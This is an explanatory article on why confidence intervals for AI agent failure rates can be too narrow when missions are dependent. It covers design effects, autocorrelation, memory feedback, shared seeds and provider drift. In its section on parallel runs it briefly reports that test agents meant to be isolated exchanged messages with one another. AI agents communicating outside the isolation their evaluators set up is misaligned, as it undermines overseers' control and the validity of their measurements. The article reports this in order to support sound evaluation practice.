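# Design effects and autocorrelation in sequential agent evaluation: why independent-trial confidence intervals can be too narrow

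## What a confidence interval on an agent's failure rate assumes

An AI agent is a program that works through a task in many steps and chooses its own actions, for instance while fixing a bug or steering a simulated robot. Evaluators usually estimate how often an agent fails by running it on many tasks, one after another, and counting the failures. They then put a confidence interval around the observed failure rate to show how much it could have varied by chance. Most formulas for that interval assume the runs are independent, like coin tosses. Runs made in sequence may not be, since a single overloaded server can make several fail in a row. When failures come in streaks, a thousand runs provide less information about the failure rate than a thousand independent runs would, so the usual interval is too narrow. Autocorrelation describes the streaks, and the design effect measures the resulting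 loss of precision.

A *mission* is one complete run of an agent on one task, scored as pass or fail. Its *failure indicator* is 1 if the mission fails and 0 if it passes. The *failure rate*, p, is the long-run probability that a mission fails, given a specified agent version, set of tools, and mix of tasks. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it with the fraction of n missions that fail, which is the average of the n failure indicators.

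A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, over many repetitions of the whole evaluation, captures the true failure rate p at least 95% of the time. The proportion of repetitions in which the interval actually contains p is the procedure's *coverage*. If a nominal 95% procedure has only 70% coverage, its intervals are too narrow, but you can't tell this from any single interval. The error is most harmful in a *certified bound*, a confidence limit issued as a guarantee, such as "this agent fails in at most 5% of missions".

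### The independent-trial standard error

A single failure indicator has variance p(1−p). If the missions are independent, the variances of the n indicators simply add up, and the observed failure rate has the standard error

√( p(1−p) / n ).

If an agent fails 50 of 1,000 missions, its observed failure rate is 5%. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or about 0.69 percentage points. Multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95% half-width of about 1.35 points, so the interval runs from roughly 3.65% to 6.35%.

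This calculation uses independence only when it adds the variances of the individual missions. In general, the variance of a sum also includes a covariance term for every pair of missions, and independence makes all of those terms zero.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which only approximates the distribution of a failure count. The approximation is worse than its popularity suggests. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) called the coverage of this interval "chaotic" and warned that the common textbook rules about when it is safe "cannot be trusted". People who issue guarantees therefore tend to use other methods.

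### The Clopper–Pearson bound

The usual alternative to the normal approximation is a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives the exact probability of each failure count when n independent trials share one failure rate.

The upper bound comes from testing candidate values of p against the data, here 50 failures in 1,000 missions. If the true rate were 5.5%, the probability of 50 or fewer failures would be about 27%, so 5.5% is quite compatible with the data. At a true rate of 6%, the probability drops to about 10%. At 6.3% it is close to 5%, and at 7% it is below 1%. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%, here about 6.3%. Higher rates are excluded because they make such a low count too improbable. Statisticians call this procedure inversion, because it turns a test of each candidate rate into a limit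 on the rate. In practice, nobody has to search by hand, because with k failures in n missions the bound equals the 95% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k+1 and n−k, which any statistics package can compute.

If an agent's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n missions in a row is (1−p)ⁿ. If all n missions pass, setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 0.30% for 1,000 missions.

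The method is called "exact", which Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, defines as having coverage of at least the stated level for every possible value of p. This holds at any sample size, and some regulators require exact intervals for that reason. Because failure counts are whole numbers, coverage usually cannot be exactly 95%, so the method errs towards higher coverage, which makes the interval wider. Thulin found that, to a good approximation, the two-sided exact interval is longer on average than the normal one by 1/n. In the running example, that adds a tenth of a percentage point to an interval 2.7 points long.

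The coverage guarantee of an "exact" interval holds for small samples and any value of p, but not for dependent trials. Thulin defends the exact approach partly by arguing that, unlike most statistical models, the binomial distribution is often one we can be sure is accurate. That is fair for items drawn at random from a production line, but missions run in sequence may not be independent, so the binomial model may not fit them.

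### Two assumptions

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to accept or reject control policies that an evaluator can query but not inspect. Each policy runs for 10,000 episodes (missions, in the vocabulary above) in each test setting, and is certified only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 5%. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.60% of its episodes, but its upper bound was 5.10%, so it was not certified. The half-point margin between the observed rate and the bound decided the result, so a margin of the wrong size could lead to the wrong decision.

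GS and colleagues state that the guarantee requires independent and identically distributed episodes, and they design the test to meet that requirement. Each episode starts from a freshly drawn state with freshly drawn noise, and resetting the simulator prevents anything from carrying over. An evaluator can do this with a simulator, but it is much harder with an agent that keeps notes from one mission to the next or works on a live website.

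"Independent and identically distributed" bundles two assumptions that fail in different ways.

The binomial formula assumes a common failure rate, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks in a pool never fail and the other half fail 10% of the time. If the evaluator draws each task independently at random, every mission has the same 5% chance of failing before its task is drawn, and the failure count is still exactly binomial. If the evaluator instead runs a fixed list with 500 tasks of each kind, the variance per mission averages 0.045, compared with 0.0475 under the binomial formula, so the usual standard error is slightly too large. Unequal difficulty therefore has little effect on the interval's width, but it changes the meaning of p, which is now an average over this particular mix of tasks. Even if the upper limit on that average is 6.3%, a customer who sends the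 agent only the hard half will see about 10% of tasks fail.

Of the two assumptions, independence is the more dangerous to violate. Two missions are independent if the outcome of one carries no information about the outcome of the other. Suppose the failure rate changes by chance and each change lasts a while. For example, it might be 5% most of the day but rise to 30% for an hour when a server is overloaded. An evaluator who sees a failure has some evidence that the rate has risen, and should expect the next mission to be more likely than usual to fail. The missions in that hour are dependent because they share a failure rate that changed by chance and wasn't known in advance. A formula that uses only the number of failures and the number of missions cannot detect this dependence.

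### Small samples are a different fault

Much of the literature on error bars that are too small in AI evaluation concerns causes other than dependence between trials. In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using intervals based on the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The theorem justifies the normal approximation for large samples, but these smaller benchmarks are increasingly common because expert-written questions are so expensive.

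The standard error is estimated from the observed failure rate, which causes problems when failures are rare. If a model passes all 20 missions, the observed failure rate and the estimated standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width, even though 20 passes don't prove that the model never fails. If it fails 3 of the 20, the lower limit is below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. Bowyer and colleagues found both defects in results from a 20-question benchmark of tool use.

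Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations with known success rates. They drew 100 values of the true success rate and, for each value, generated 200 independent datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. On small datasets, coverage fell well below the stated level for normal-approximation intervals and for intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the data. The Wilson interval, a more reliable approximation, did well, as did simple Bayesian intervals. They recommend these two over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too wide in practice. That advice is sensible for comparing models on a leaderboard, but for a certified bound, a slightly too cautious limit is a much less serious error than one that covers the true rate less often than stated.

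These problems all come from the normal approximation, and they shrink as the sample grows. Bowyer and colleagues do not object to using it on benchmarks with thousands of independent questions.

Another of their simulations tested dependence between questions, which came in groups of five with a shared difficulty, as when a reading test asks several questions about one passage. Intervals that ignored the grouping, including Clopper–Pearson, still missed their stated coverage with 300 questions, the largest size tested. Intervals based on a standard error corrected for the groups also missed it on small datasets. Only a Bayesian model that included the grouping reached the right coverage at every size.

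### Autocorrelation, design effect and effective sample size

Here are two logs of 40 missions each, in the order of execution, with F for a failure and a dot for a pass.

```
Log A   ..F....F.F  ......F...  F.....FF..  ..F.......
Log B   ..........  .FFFFF....  ....FFF...  ..........
```

Both logs contain 8 failures in 40 missions, so both give an observed failure rate of 20% and a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 33%, which depends only on those counts. But the two estimates are unlikely to be equally precise. The eight failures in Log A are separate, while those in Log B look more like two bad patches. If the evaluator ran another 40 missions, there might be no bad patches or four, so the failure count would vary much more between repetitions than in Log A.

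Log B seems to show *serial dependence*, meaning that the outcome of one mission helps predict the outcomes of missions near it in time. A simple way to see this is the *repeat-failure probability*, r, the probability that a mission fails given that the one before it failed. In Log A, one of the 8 failures is immediately followed by another. In Log B, six of the 8 are, or 75%, compared with an overall failure rate of 20%.

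The *lag-k autocorrelation*, ρₖ, expresses the same idea as a correlation between failure indicators k missions apart in execution order. For independent missions, it is zero at every lag. The lag-1 value computed from Log A is about −0.10, which could easily be noise in a log this short, and the value from Log B is about 0.68.

Sometimes outcomes are dependent within groups of missions that share something, such as a memory store or an hour on the same server. Each such group is a *session*, and the *intraclass correlation* is the correlation between any two outcomes from the same session.

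The *design effect*, D, is the true variance of the observed failure rate divided by the variance that independent missions would give. The term comes from survey research, where interviewing several people in one village is cheaper than interviewing the same number scattered across a country, but yields less information. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, Kish coined it in 1965 for the ratio of an estimate's variance under a complex sample design to its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. In an agent evaluation, the order and grouping of the missions correspond to the sample design. When D is 1, the variance is the same as it would be for independent missions. D can be below 1, for instance if failures tend to alternate with passes, but streaks raise it.

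Dividing the number of missions by D gives the *effective sample size*, n_eff, which is the number of independent missions that would give the same variance. If D is 4 in the running example, n_eff for the 1,000 missions is 250. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of D, so the half-width doubles from 1.35 to 2.70 percentage points and the corrected interval is about 2.3% to 7.7%.

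If an evaluator overlooked this and reported plus or minus 1.35 points as a 95% interval, the interval would capture the true rate only about 67% of the time. Running more missions would not improve that coverage, because the reported half-width and the correct one both shrink with the square root of n. As long as D stays at 4, the reported half-width is half the correct one, even after a million missions. The exact method is conservative, but not enough to help much. For 1,000 missions, Thulin's approximation gives an extra tenth of a point, which absorbs a design effect of only about 1.08.

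A design effect applies to one estimate under one set of conditions. Kalton and colleagues note that different estimates from the same survey have different design effects, and they advise against automatically using a value from one survey to design another. Likewise, a design effect measured for last year's model on a quiet server is weak evidence about this year's model on a busy one. Evaluators who have no value they trust sometimes assume one to make the bound more cautious, whether or not the data show any dependence. This *conceded design effect* protects the bound's guarantee only if the true design effect is no larger.

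## What successive missions share, and how to run them so that they share less

The size of the true design effect depends on what the missions have in common. Missions are dependent when they share something that affects their outcomes and would turn out differently if the evaluator ran the whole evaluation again. A file of notes that the agent writes as it works is an example, because it would fill up differently in a second evaluation, and the difference would affect every mission in which the agent read it. Every mission also uses the same agent, but this does not make them dependent, because the agent is one of the stated conditions that define p and would be the same in a second evaluation.

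When missions share something that could have turned out differently, such as the agent's notes, the evaluator can replace it before every mission to end the sharing. The evaluator can instead include it in the stated conditions, which keeps the bound valid but limits it to an agent with those particular notes. If the evaluator does neither, the design effect has to be large enough to account for the sharing.

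### Memory and files carried between missions

Agents often save notes or summaries of past work and reread them later. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied a very simple form of this loop. Their agent uses a store of records to answer one question about a figure for an invented company. The store starts with ten records, nine of which give the figure with one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, the program draws eight records at random, shows them to a language model, and adds the model's answer to the store. It never deletes records.

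If each answer counts as a very short mission, the missions within a run can be about as dependent as missions can be. Chen and colleagues print the two most extreme of 44 runs with one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model answered correctly 148 times out of 150 in one run and never in the other. Both runs began with the same evidence, in which seven of eight records were false. The model then gave the true figure in one run and repeated the false one in the other, and nearly all its later answers in each run went the same way. An evaluator who pooled the 300 answers would report a failure rate of 51%, plus or minus 5.7 percentage points. But there were only two runs, and a third could add almost 150 passes or almost 150 failures.

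These two runs are extremes, but runs in the middle are rare. Of 220 runs across five models, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, 37 with less than a third, and 10 in between.

The cause is feedback, since each false answer adds a false record, which makes the next false answer more likely. Gemma gave a false answer 10% of the time when six of the eight records were false, and 93% of the time when seven were. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues replaced the model with a coin of fixed bias, which ignores the store, and 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle.

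Longer sessions would not average this out. In 12 of the first 15 runs, the direction in which the store had moved after two steps predicted the final outcome, and the direction after 30 steps was no better a predictor. Starting with a bigger store did little to reduce the spread of outcomes. If successive answers were independent given the state of the store, starting with 80 records instead of 10 should have shrunk the spread by a factor of 2.83, but it shrank by a factor of only 1.07.

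The exact rates are specific to this set-up, so an evaluator should not apply them elsewhere. A store that starts 90% false is a harsh test, although Gemma's runs also split ten to ten when only one of the ten starting records was false. The retrieval method matters more: when the program picked records by similarity to the question instead of at random, the share of mostly false endings from that cleaner start fell from 45% to zero in two models. The study still shows that a memory can make 150 missions nearly equivalent to a single observation.

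The simplest remedy is to start each mission from a clean state, as GS and colleagues do by resetting their simulator before every episode. For a language-model agent, that means a new container or virtual machine, an empty notes folder, a database restored from backup, and a new account on any website that stores data about its users. Evaluators can reset only what they control. A policy that a vendor runs as a remote service, for instance, could keep its memory across simulator resets.

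Filtering the memory is a poor substitute for emptying it. Chen and colleagues tried a rule that admits a new answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved records. When most of the stored records were false at the start, the rule kept out corrections, and the three models they retested all ended with stores that were 99.4% false.

Some products keep their memory between missions on purpose, though, and an agent that starts with an empty notes folder may have a quite different failure rate from the same agent after a month of work. To measure the failure rate after a month of work, an evaluator has to run many separate sessions, each with its own memory and each as long as a session in real use. The missions within a session can then depend on each other to any degree, provided the analysis treats the session as the unit and the number of sessions as the sample size.

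### One seed or starting state behind many missions

Restoring the same snapshot before every mission prevents carry-over, but all the missions then share one starting state. If that state happens to be easy, the estimate will be too favorable however many missions are run. For this reason, GS and colleagues both reset the environment and draw a new starting state before each mission.

The same can happen when runs share a *seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the seed picks the invented company and the wrong figure. In one arm, they ran five models on each of nine seeds, 45 runs in all, and recorded how much of each store was false at the end. All five models finished with mostly false stores on four of the seeds and mostly true stores on the other five. The intraclass correlation between runs on the same seed was 0.69.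 With five runs per seed, the formula derived in the next section gives a design effect of 3.75, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. The standard error of the average was 0.105, but treating the runs as independent gave 0.056.

This was not apparent from the first three seeds, where differences between seeds made up 2.0% of the variance and differences between models made up 94.4%. With nine seeds, the figures were 68.8% and 14.2%. Chen and colleagues later ran 44 new seeds and recomputed the correlation, both from all 44 and from only three.

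| What they estimated | Correlation within a seed | Design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Average level, nine seeds | 0.69 | 3.75 |
| Average level, 44 new seeds | 0.64 to 0.67 | 3.56 to 3.66 |
| The same level from three of the 44 seeds | 0.08 to 0.17 | 1.33 to 1.68 |
| Difference between two arms, 44 seeds | 0.04 to 0.12 | 1.14 to 1.47 |

A pilot with three seeds provides only three independent samples of the variation between seeds, however many times the evaluator runs each one. If the three happen to be alike, the correlation looks small. A low design effect from a pilot is therefore reassuring only if the pilot covered many seeds.

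The 0.69 measures how similarly five different models behave on the same seed, not how similarly one agent behaves across repeated missions. It is also an average of pairwise correlations that ranged from 0.18 to 0.99. Chen and colleagues provide slightly more direct evidence, because they accidentally ran a sweep of 45 runs twice with the same seeds. In each of the three arms, the number of runs that ended mostly false changed by at most one in 15. These totals can hide changes in individual runs, but repeating the old seeds seems to have given them little new information.

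Repeated tasks behave in much the same way. In *UNSATZ*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested agents on 80 simulated systems. The agent buys experiments within a budget and must find equations that predict the system's behavior. Two agents, based on DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, tried every system three times, with new measurement noise on each attempt. A repeat attempt had the same outcome as the first on 88% of systems.

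That agreement is high partly because both agents fail most worlds. The correlation corrects for this. If two attempts each succeed with probability q and have correlation ρ, they disagree with probability 2q(1−q)(1−ρ). Here they disagreed 12% of the time and q was about 0.21, which gives a correlation of about 0.64. For GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which repeated only 20 of the worlds, the agreement was 78% and the same calculation gives about 0.56.

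A correlation this high makes a benchmark score look more reliable than it is. DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 worlds in its three rounds. If each round had used 80 new worlds, the score would typically have moved by three or four worlds from chance alone. The scores were steady because each round reused the same worlds, and they provide little evidence of how the agent would do on others. If p is the average over exactly these 80 worlds, the choice of worlds is fixed by definition, and repeats make the estimate more precise. If p is meant to cover any world that the generator could produce, a new world improves the estimate more than another attempt at an old one.

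Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, provide a more lopsided example. They studied how agents recover from failed tasks, using 864 episodes that started from only 12 saved states of failure. They ran each combination of three models and three recovery actions eight times from each state. With the worst-performing model, two independent rounds agreed on the best recovery action 85.4% of the time, but in every case of agreement all the actions had failed in both rounds and so tied for best. The 864 episodes are a generous sample for a claim about these 12 states, but a claim about failed tasks in general rests on 12 tasks, and the extra repeats help only to the extent that outcomes vary between attempts at the same task.

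The evaluator should draw a new seed and a new starting state for every mission, and use any spare budget to run missions with more new seeds and states instead of repeats. When there aren't enough seeds or starting states for every mission, the log should record which ones each mission used. To test the effect of losing the link between outcomes and saved states, Xu and colleagues kept each action's outcomes but shuffled which state each outcome belonged to. This changed 8 to 13% of their detailed conclusions.

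### Similar tasks run back to back

Failures often concentrate in particular kinds of task. In the benchmark of Ji and colleagues, Muse Spark 1.3 solved all 12 spatial worlds but only 1 of the 16 that involve random processes. GPT 6 Astra solved 8 of the 12 network worlds, while the other eight agents together solved 4 in 96 attempts. An evaluator who ran the worlds one kind at a time would therefore record many long streaks of successes or failures.

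This order does not make the estimate less precise, as long as the missions do not affect one another and conditions stay the same. Muse Spark solves 24 of the 80 worlds in any order, so the order cannot change the variance of that count. How the evaluator chose the tasks does matter. With a fixed list of tasks, the usual standard error is too large, as the earlier example of easy and hard tasks showed. Ji and colleagues, who hold their 20 subject areas fixed, put the standard error of a score at 3.7 percentage points, while the binomial formula would give between 4.6 and 5.6 for their nine agents.

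Random order is still useful, because conditions change and missions sometimes affect one another. If the server slows down for an hour during a sorted run, the slowdown affects mostly one kind of task, and the evaluator may conclude that those tasks are hard. Random order spreads the effect over all kinds. It also keeps an agent with a memory from getting ten near-copies of a task in a row, each with the last answer still in its notes. And if the money runs out halfway, the first half of a shuffled list, unlike that of a sorted one, is a fair sample of the whole.

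Shuffling also makes streaks of failures easier to interpret. In a sorted log, a streak could come from the tasks or from the time of day. Shuffling removes the expectation that neighbouring missions have similar content, so a streak suggests that something affected missions run around the same time.

Shuffling does not make related tasks independent. Benchmark tasks often come in families, such as ten variants of one template, and an agent that is bad at the template may fail all ten, wherever they stand in the list. Shuffling breaks up the streak of failures but leaves the extra variance, so an evaluator who looks only at neighbouring missions would find no autocorrelation and wrongly conclude that the design effect is 1. The log should therefore record each task's template, so that the analysis can group missions by family as well as by time. Using only one variant per template is better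 still, if there are enough templates.

Randomizing the task order also does not help against a shift that lasts for the whole run. If the provider serves a slightly worse version of the model from the first mission to the last, the change affects every mission, whatever the order.

### Changes on the provider's side

Most evaluators reach the model through a provider's servers and cannot see what happens on them. When demand is high, a provider might shorten prompts, send requests to a compressed version of the model, or restrict the words the model can choose from. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) listed these possibilities in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* and looked for their effect. From August to October 2025, they sent the same multiple-choice physics problem to one fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours. They collected 6,930 answers and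 scored each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The mean score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

They averaged the ten scores at each time point and used Fourier analysis to split the resulting series into waves of different lengths. They found no steady drift over the three months, but six wavelengths stood out, from about 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together, these waves accounted for 20.3% of the variance and made the score vary by 0.139 between its highest and lowest points. Tschisgale and Wulff conclude that performance follows a daily rhythm which itself changes over the week.

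The 20.3% is a share of the variance of ten-answer averages, not of single answers, which vary far more. It also looks too large for a real rhythm. Even if the model never changes, the average of ten independent answers with a standard deviation of 0.260 has a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.00676. The six waves have a combined variance of 0.00139, and if this is 20.3% of the total, the total is about 0.0069. Chance variation in the ten answers therefore accounts for nearly all the variation in the series. A real rhythm of the reported size would have added to that chance variation and raised the total to about 0.0080.

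The test for the waves was also lenient. Tschisgale and Wulff accepted a wavelength if its signal was stronger than in 95% of random shuffles of the data. They report six such wavelengths, but their method examines 87, so about four would pass in pure noise. They mention no correction for this. One of the six, at 21.0 hours, is where a daily rhythm that varies over the week should produce a peak. But the matching peak is at 30.9 hours instead of the predicted 28.0, and there is none at 24 hours.

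The study is weak evidence for a rhythm and fairly good evidence that the shared time slot had little effect on each answer. Based on the numbers above, the design effect of grouping ten answers in a slot is about 1.01 to 1.03, and with some 700 averages the uncertainty range easily includes 1. The study tested only one model, now an old one, on one problem.

A small shift that affects every answer in a time slot can matter in a large evaluation. Suppose the true average varied between slots with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little for this study to detect. An evaluator who sent 1,000 queries in one slot would compute a standard error of about 0.008, which is smaller than the shift they had missed. With only ten answers per slot, the shift is hard to detect because the standard error is about 0.08.

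Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Discovery*, made a similar check with an actual agent. They had GPT-4.1 analyse particle-physics data on five days, including a weekend, with 16 runs planned for each configuration. The servers responded faster at the weekend, but the average results hardly changed. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which Diefenbacher and colleagues consider normal fluctuation.

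That reading is reasonable. If each run had a steady 15% chance of failing, a week like theirs would contain at least one day with five or more failures about a third of the time. But 16 runs a day could have revealed only a large change in the failure rate. The stable averages are even less informative about such a change, because they include only the runs that succeeded.

An outage is the plainest example of a shared cause, though neither study included one. If the service goes down for ten minutes, every mission in progress may fail at once. The evaluator has to decide before the run whether to count such missions. They should count if p describes what a customer will experience, but can be left out if p describes the agent on a working service and the certificate says so. Deciding afterwards is risky because an evaluator who looks for excuses only among the failures will find some. Xu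 and colleagues did report different outcomes separately. Of their 864 episodes, 364 reached the program that checks the result, 487 broke down because the model did not follow the required protocol, and 13 had a fault in the software that connects the agent to the benchmark.

To catch changes on the provider's side, the log should record each mission's start and end times, the exact model version and the response times. A slow hour will then be visible in the log even if the provider never announces it.

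### Runs that can reach one another

Running missions in parallel saves time, but it gives them more to share. Twenty agents on one machine compete for memory and processor time, and when the machine stalls, several reach their time limits together. Agents that use the same account can exhaust its request limit for everyone. If they all practise on the same test shop, the agent that buys the last item in stock makes the task impossible for any that still need it.

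Agents may also communicate. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that test agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages. When agents can do this, the outcome of one mission can depend directly on another, and the dependence need not follow the order of the log.

Each mission should get its own files, credentials and copy of every service it can change. The evaluator should also test the separation, for instance by leaving a file in one mission's workspace and trying to read it from another. Where some sharing is unavoidable, the evaluator should log each mission's machine, account and start time, because two missions that overlapped on one server may have more in common than two that are adjacent in the list.

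### Alternating the agents in a comparison

An evaluator who wants to know which of two agents fails less often can benefit from shared conditions by giving both agents the same seeds and tasks and alternating between them, instead of running one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. If a slow server then adds three percentage points to both failure rates, the difference between them stays the same.

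The last row of the table above shows how well this can work. On the same 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for the average level in each arm and at most 1.47 for the difference between two arms. In the earlier set of nine seeds, the usual calculation even slightly overstated the standard error of the difference, giving 0.037 when the corrected value was 0.034.

This cancellation does not help a certified bound, which concerns the failure rate of one agent. The three points from the slow server are still in both agents' rates, so an evaluator who has seen small design effects in a comparison should not assume they will be as small for a bound.

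### Which period a bound speaks for

Suppose an agent fails 3% of its missions on most days, but 13% on one day in five, at random, when its provider is overloaded. Over the year it fails 5% of the time. An evaluator runs 1,000 missions on one ordinary afternoon, sees 30 failures and computes a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 4%. This bound is correct for that afternoon. The missions all had the same 3% chance of failing and did not affect one another, so the design effect is 1. But the bound is below the yearly failure rate of 5%. If many evaluators did the same on randomly chosen days, only about a quarter of their bounds would reach the yearly rate.

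The design effect for one set of 1,000 missions therefore depends on which failure rate the bound is supposed to cover. It is 1 for the afternoon's rate and about 35 for the year's rate. No analysis of the log can reveal the second figure, because the log contains only one day, just as a pilot on one seed cannot show how much seeds differ.

Spreading the missions over more days makes the estimate more precise and takes little extra effort. If the evaluator runs 50 missions on each of 20 randomly chosen days, the standard error for the yearly rate falls from 4.1 percentage points to 1.1. The independent-trial formula still gives 0.7, so it needs some correction, but the evaluator now has 20 days of data from which to estimate that correction. Twenty consecutive days would be less useful than 20 scattered ones if bad spells tend to last a week.

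Tschisgale and Wulff recommend collecting data over at least one full week, or a whole number of weeks, at evenly spaced times and at least once a day. This takes little effort and is worth doing even if one doubts the rhythm they report. Evenly spaced runs estimate average performance across all hours, but customers may use an agent more at some hours than others. If most of its work arrives during office hours, the evaluator should draw the same proportion of start times from those hours.

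Many evaluations are much shorter than a week. For example, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) certifies a lower bound on the success rate of several agents working together, and the campaign behind that bound lasted four hours. A short run can support a good bound for the conditions during that run, which may be all a developer needs when checking a new version before release. To extend the bound to other days, the evaluator needs evidence from outside the run that those days are similar.

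Even a year of missions would not cover conditions that arise later. The provider may replace the model, or a website may change its layout and break half the tasks. A certificate should therefore state the dates and hours of the missions, the agent version, the tools and the mix of tasks. A later buyer has to judge whether those conditions still hold.

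## How dependence between missions widens the interval

Using separate files, new seeds and start times on many different days reduces what missions share, but rarely eliminates it. The remaining dependence widens the interval by an amount that can be calculated from the correlations between pairs of missions.

### Adding up the covariances

The observed failure rate is the sum of n failure indicators, divided by n. The variance of a sum is the total of the covariances between all its terms, counting each term with itself and each pair in both orders. It helps to set these out in a square table with one row and one column per mission. For four missions, the correlations are:

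```
             1    2    3    4
Mission 1    1    ρ₁   ρ₂   ρ₃
Mission 2    ρ₁   1    ρ₁   ρ₂
Mission 3    ρ₂   ρ₁   1    ρ₁
Mission 4    ρ₃   ρ₂   ρ₁   1
```

This table is right if the series of missions is *stationary*, meaning that every mission has the same failure rate p and the correlation between two missions depends only on how far apart they are in the log. Each covariance is then p(1−p) times its entry in the table, so the variance of the sum is p(1−p) times the total of all the entries. For four missions that total is 4 + 6ρ₁ + 4ρ₂ + 2ρ₃. Lancaster University's *Descriptive statistics for stationary time series* gives the total for n missions as n + 2(n−1)ρ₁ + 2(n−2)ρ₂ + … + 2ρₙ₋₁.

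Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². The variance of the observed failure rate is therefore p(1−p)/n, the value for independent missions, multiplied by the design effect

D = 1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ, summed over all lags k from 1 to n−1.

The 1 comes from the diagonal of the table, where each mission is paired with itself. The 2 comes from counting every other pair twice, once above the diagonal and once below it. The weight (1 − k/n) reflects the number of pairs at each distance. A log of 1,000 missions contains 999 pairs of adjacent missions but only one pair that is 999 apart. If the correlations in such a log fall to nearly zero within a few dozen missions, the weights on the larger correlations are all close to 1, and D is approximately 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations.

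### Why small correlations add up

Suppose each mission has a correlation of 0.01 with each of the 50 missions before it and the 50 after it, and none with the rest. In a log of 1,000 missions, D is then 1.97, so the log contains about half as much information as 1,000 independent missions would. None of the 50 correlations would stand out, because even in a log of 1,000 independent missions, an estimated autocorrelation typically differs from zero by about 0.03, by the large-sample approximation in Gu (2024, *Stationary Stochastic Processes*). If every pair of missions in the log had a correlation of 0.001, D would be 2.0.

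Design effects are much larger in recordings of continuous signals. *Statistical Test Planning for the F-47 ANS*, a USAFA ECE course text on testing an aircraft's navigation system, considers a 15-minute run that records position error ten times a second. The error has a correlation time of about 15 seconds, so the 9,000 readings carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, a design effect of 300. The test needs a longer run, because readings taken more often would nearly repeat their neighbors. Missions have smaller design effects because chance also affects each one independently.

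D levels off as the log grows if correlations fade quickly with distance, as in the 50-mission example and the navigation run, but it keeps growing if they fade slowly enough or not at all. *M-CaStLe* (2026), which deals with measurements on a grid in space and time, shows that when correlations shrink with distance k in proportion to k^−α, with α between 0 and 1, D grows in proportion to n^(1−α). For example, if the correlation is 0.05 between adjacent missions and falls with the inverse square root of distance, D is about 5 over 1,000 missions and about 43 over 100,000. A hundred times as many missions would then provide only about 12 times as much information. Something like this could happen if conditions drift on many time scales at once, from minutes to months.

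### When only the previous outcome matters

The simplest model of streaks has two states, pass and fail, and the probability that a mission fails depends only on the outcome of the previous mission. Klotz's *Statistical Inference in Bernoulli Trials with Dependence* (1973) describes this model with two numbers, the failure rate p and the probability r that a failure is followed by another failure. Crow and Miles's *Confidence Limits for Digital Error Rates from Dependent Transmissions* uses the model to put confidence limits on the error rates of digital communication systems.

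Suppose an agent fails 4% of the time after a pass and 24% of the time after a failure. In the long run, its failure rate must satisfy p = 0.24p + 0.04(1−p), which gives p = 5%, the rate in the running example. The probability that two adjacent missions both fail is p times r. Independence would make it p², and dividing the difference by the variance p(1−p) gives the lag-1 autocorrelation:

ρ = (r − p) / (1 − p) = 0.19 / 0.95 = 0.2.

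The effect of one failure fades quickly. After a failure, the next mission fails with probability 24%, 19 points above the usual 5%. The second mission after it fails with probability 8.8%, or 3.8 points above, and the third with probability 5.8%. The excess shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step, so the correlation at lag k is 0.2ᵏ. By the same argument, ρₖ = ρᵏ for any such chain.

The correlations therefore form a geometric series, which adds up to ρ/(1−ρ). As the log grows, D tends to

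1 + 2ρ/(1−ρ) = (1+ρ)/(1−ρ).

In the example, this factor is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5. With 1,000 missions, the effective sample size is 667, and the half-width of the 95% interval grows from 1.35 to 1.65 percentage points. The variance formula for two-state chains in *Reviving the Two-state Markov Chain Approach (Technical Report)* (2015) gives the same factor.

The clustering in a log like this looks mild. Streaks of failures average 1.3 missions, compared with 1.05 if missions were independent. About 12 of the roughly 50 failures directly follow another failure, whereas chance alone would produce two or three.

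The chain is easy to use because it needs only p and r, but those two numbers determine D only if the model is right. A different agent might normally fail 2% of its missions but fail 32% of them while its provider is overloaded. Suppose the overloads start at random, last 50 missions on average and take up a tenth of the time. This agent's failure rate is also 5%, and 21% of its failures are directly followed by another, slightly fewer than in the chain above. A two-state chain with those figures would have a D of 1.4, but this agent's D over 1,000 missions is about 15, because the correlation starts at about 0.17 and shrinks by only 2% with each lag. The chain suits an agent that is thrown off by its last failure and soon recovers, but it can greatly underestimate D when the cause of failures persists regardless of the last outcome.

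### What an uncorrected interval covers

An evaluator who ignores dependence reports a half-width of 1.96 independent-trial standard errors. The true standard error is √D times larger, so the interval reaches only 1.96/√D true standard errors to each side. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the coverage is

2Φ(1.96/√D) − 1.

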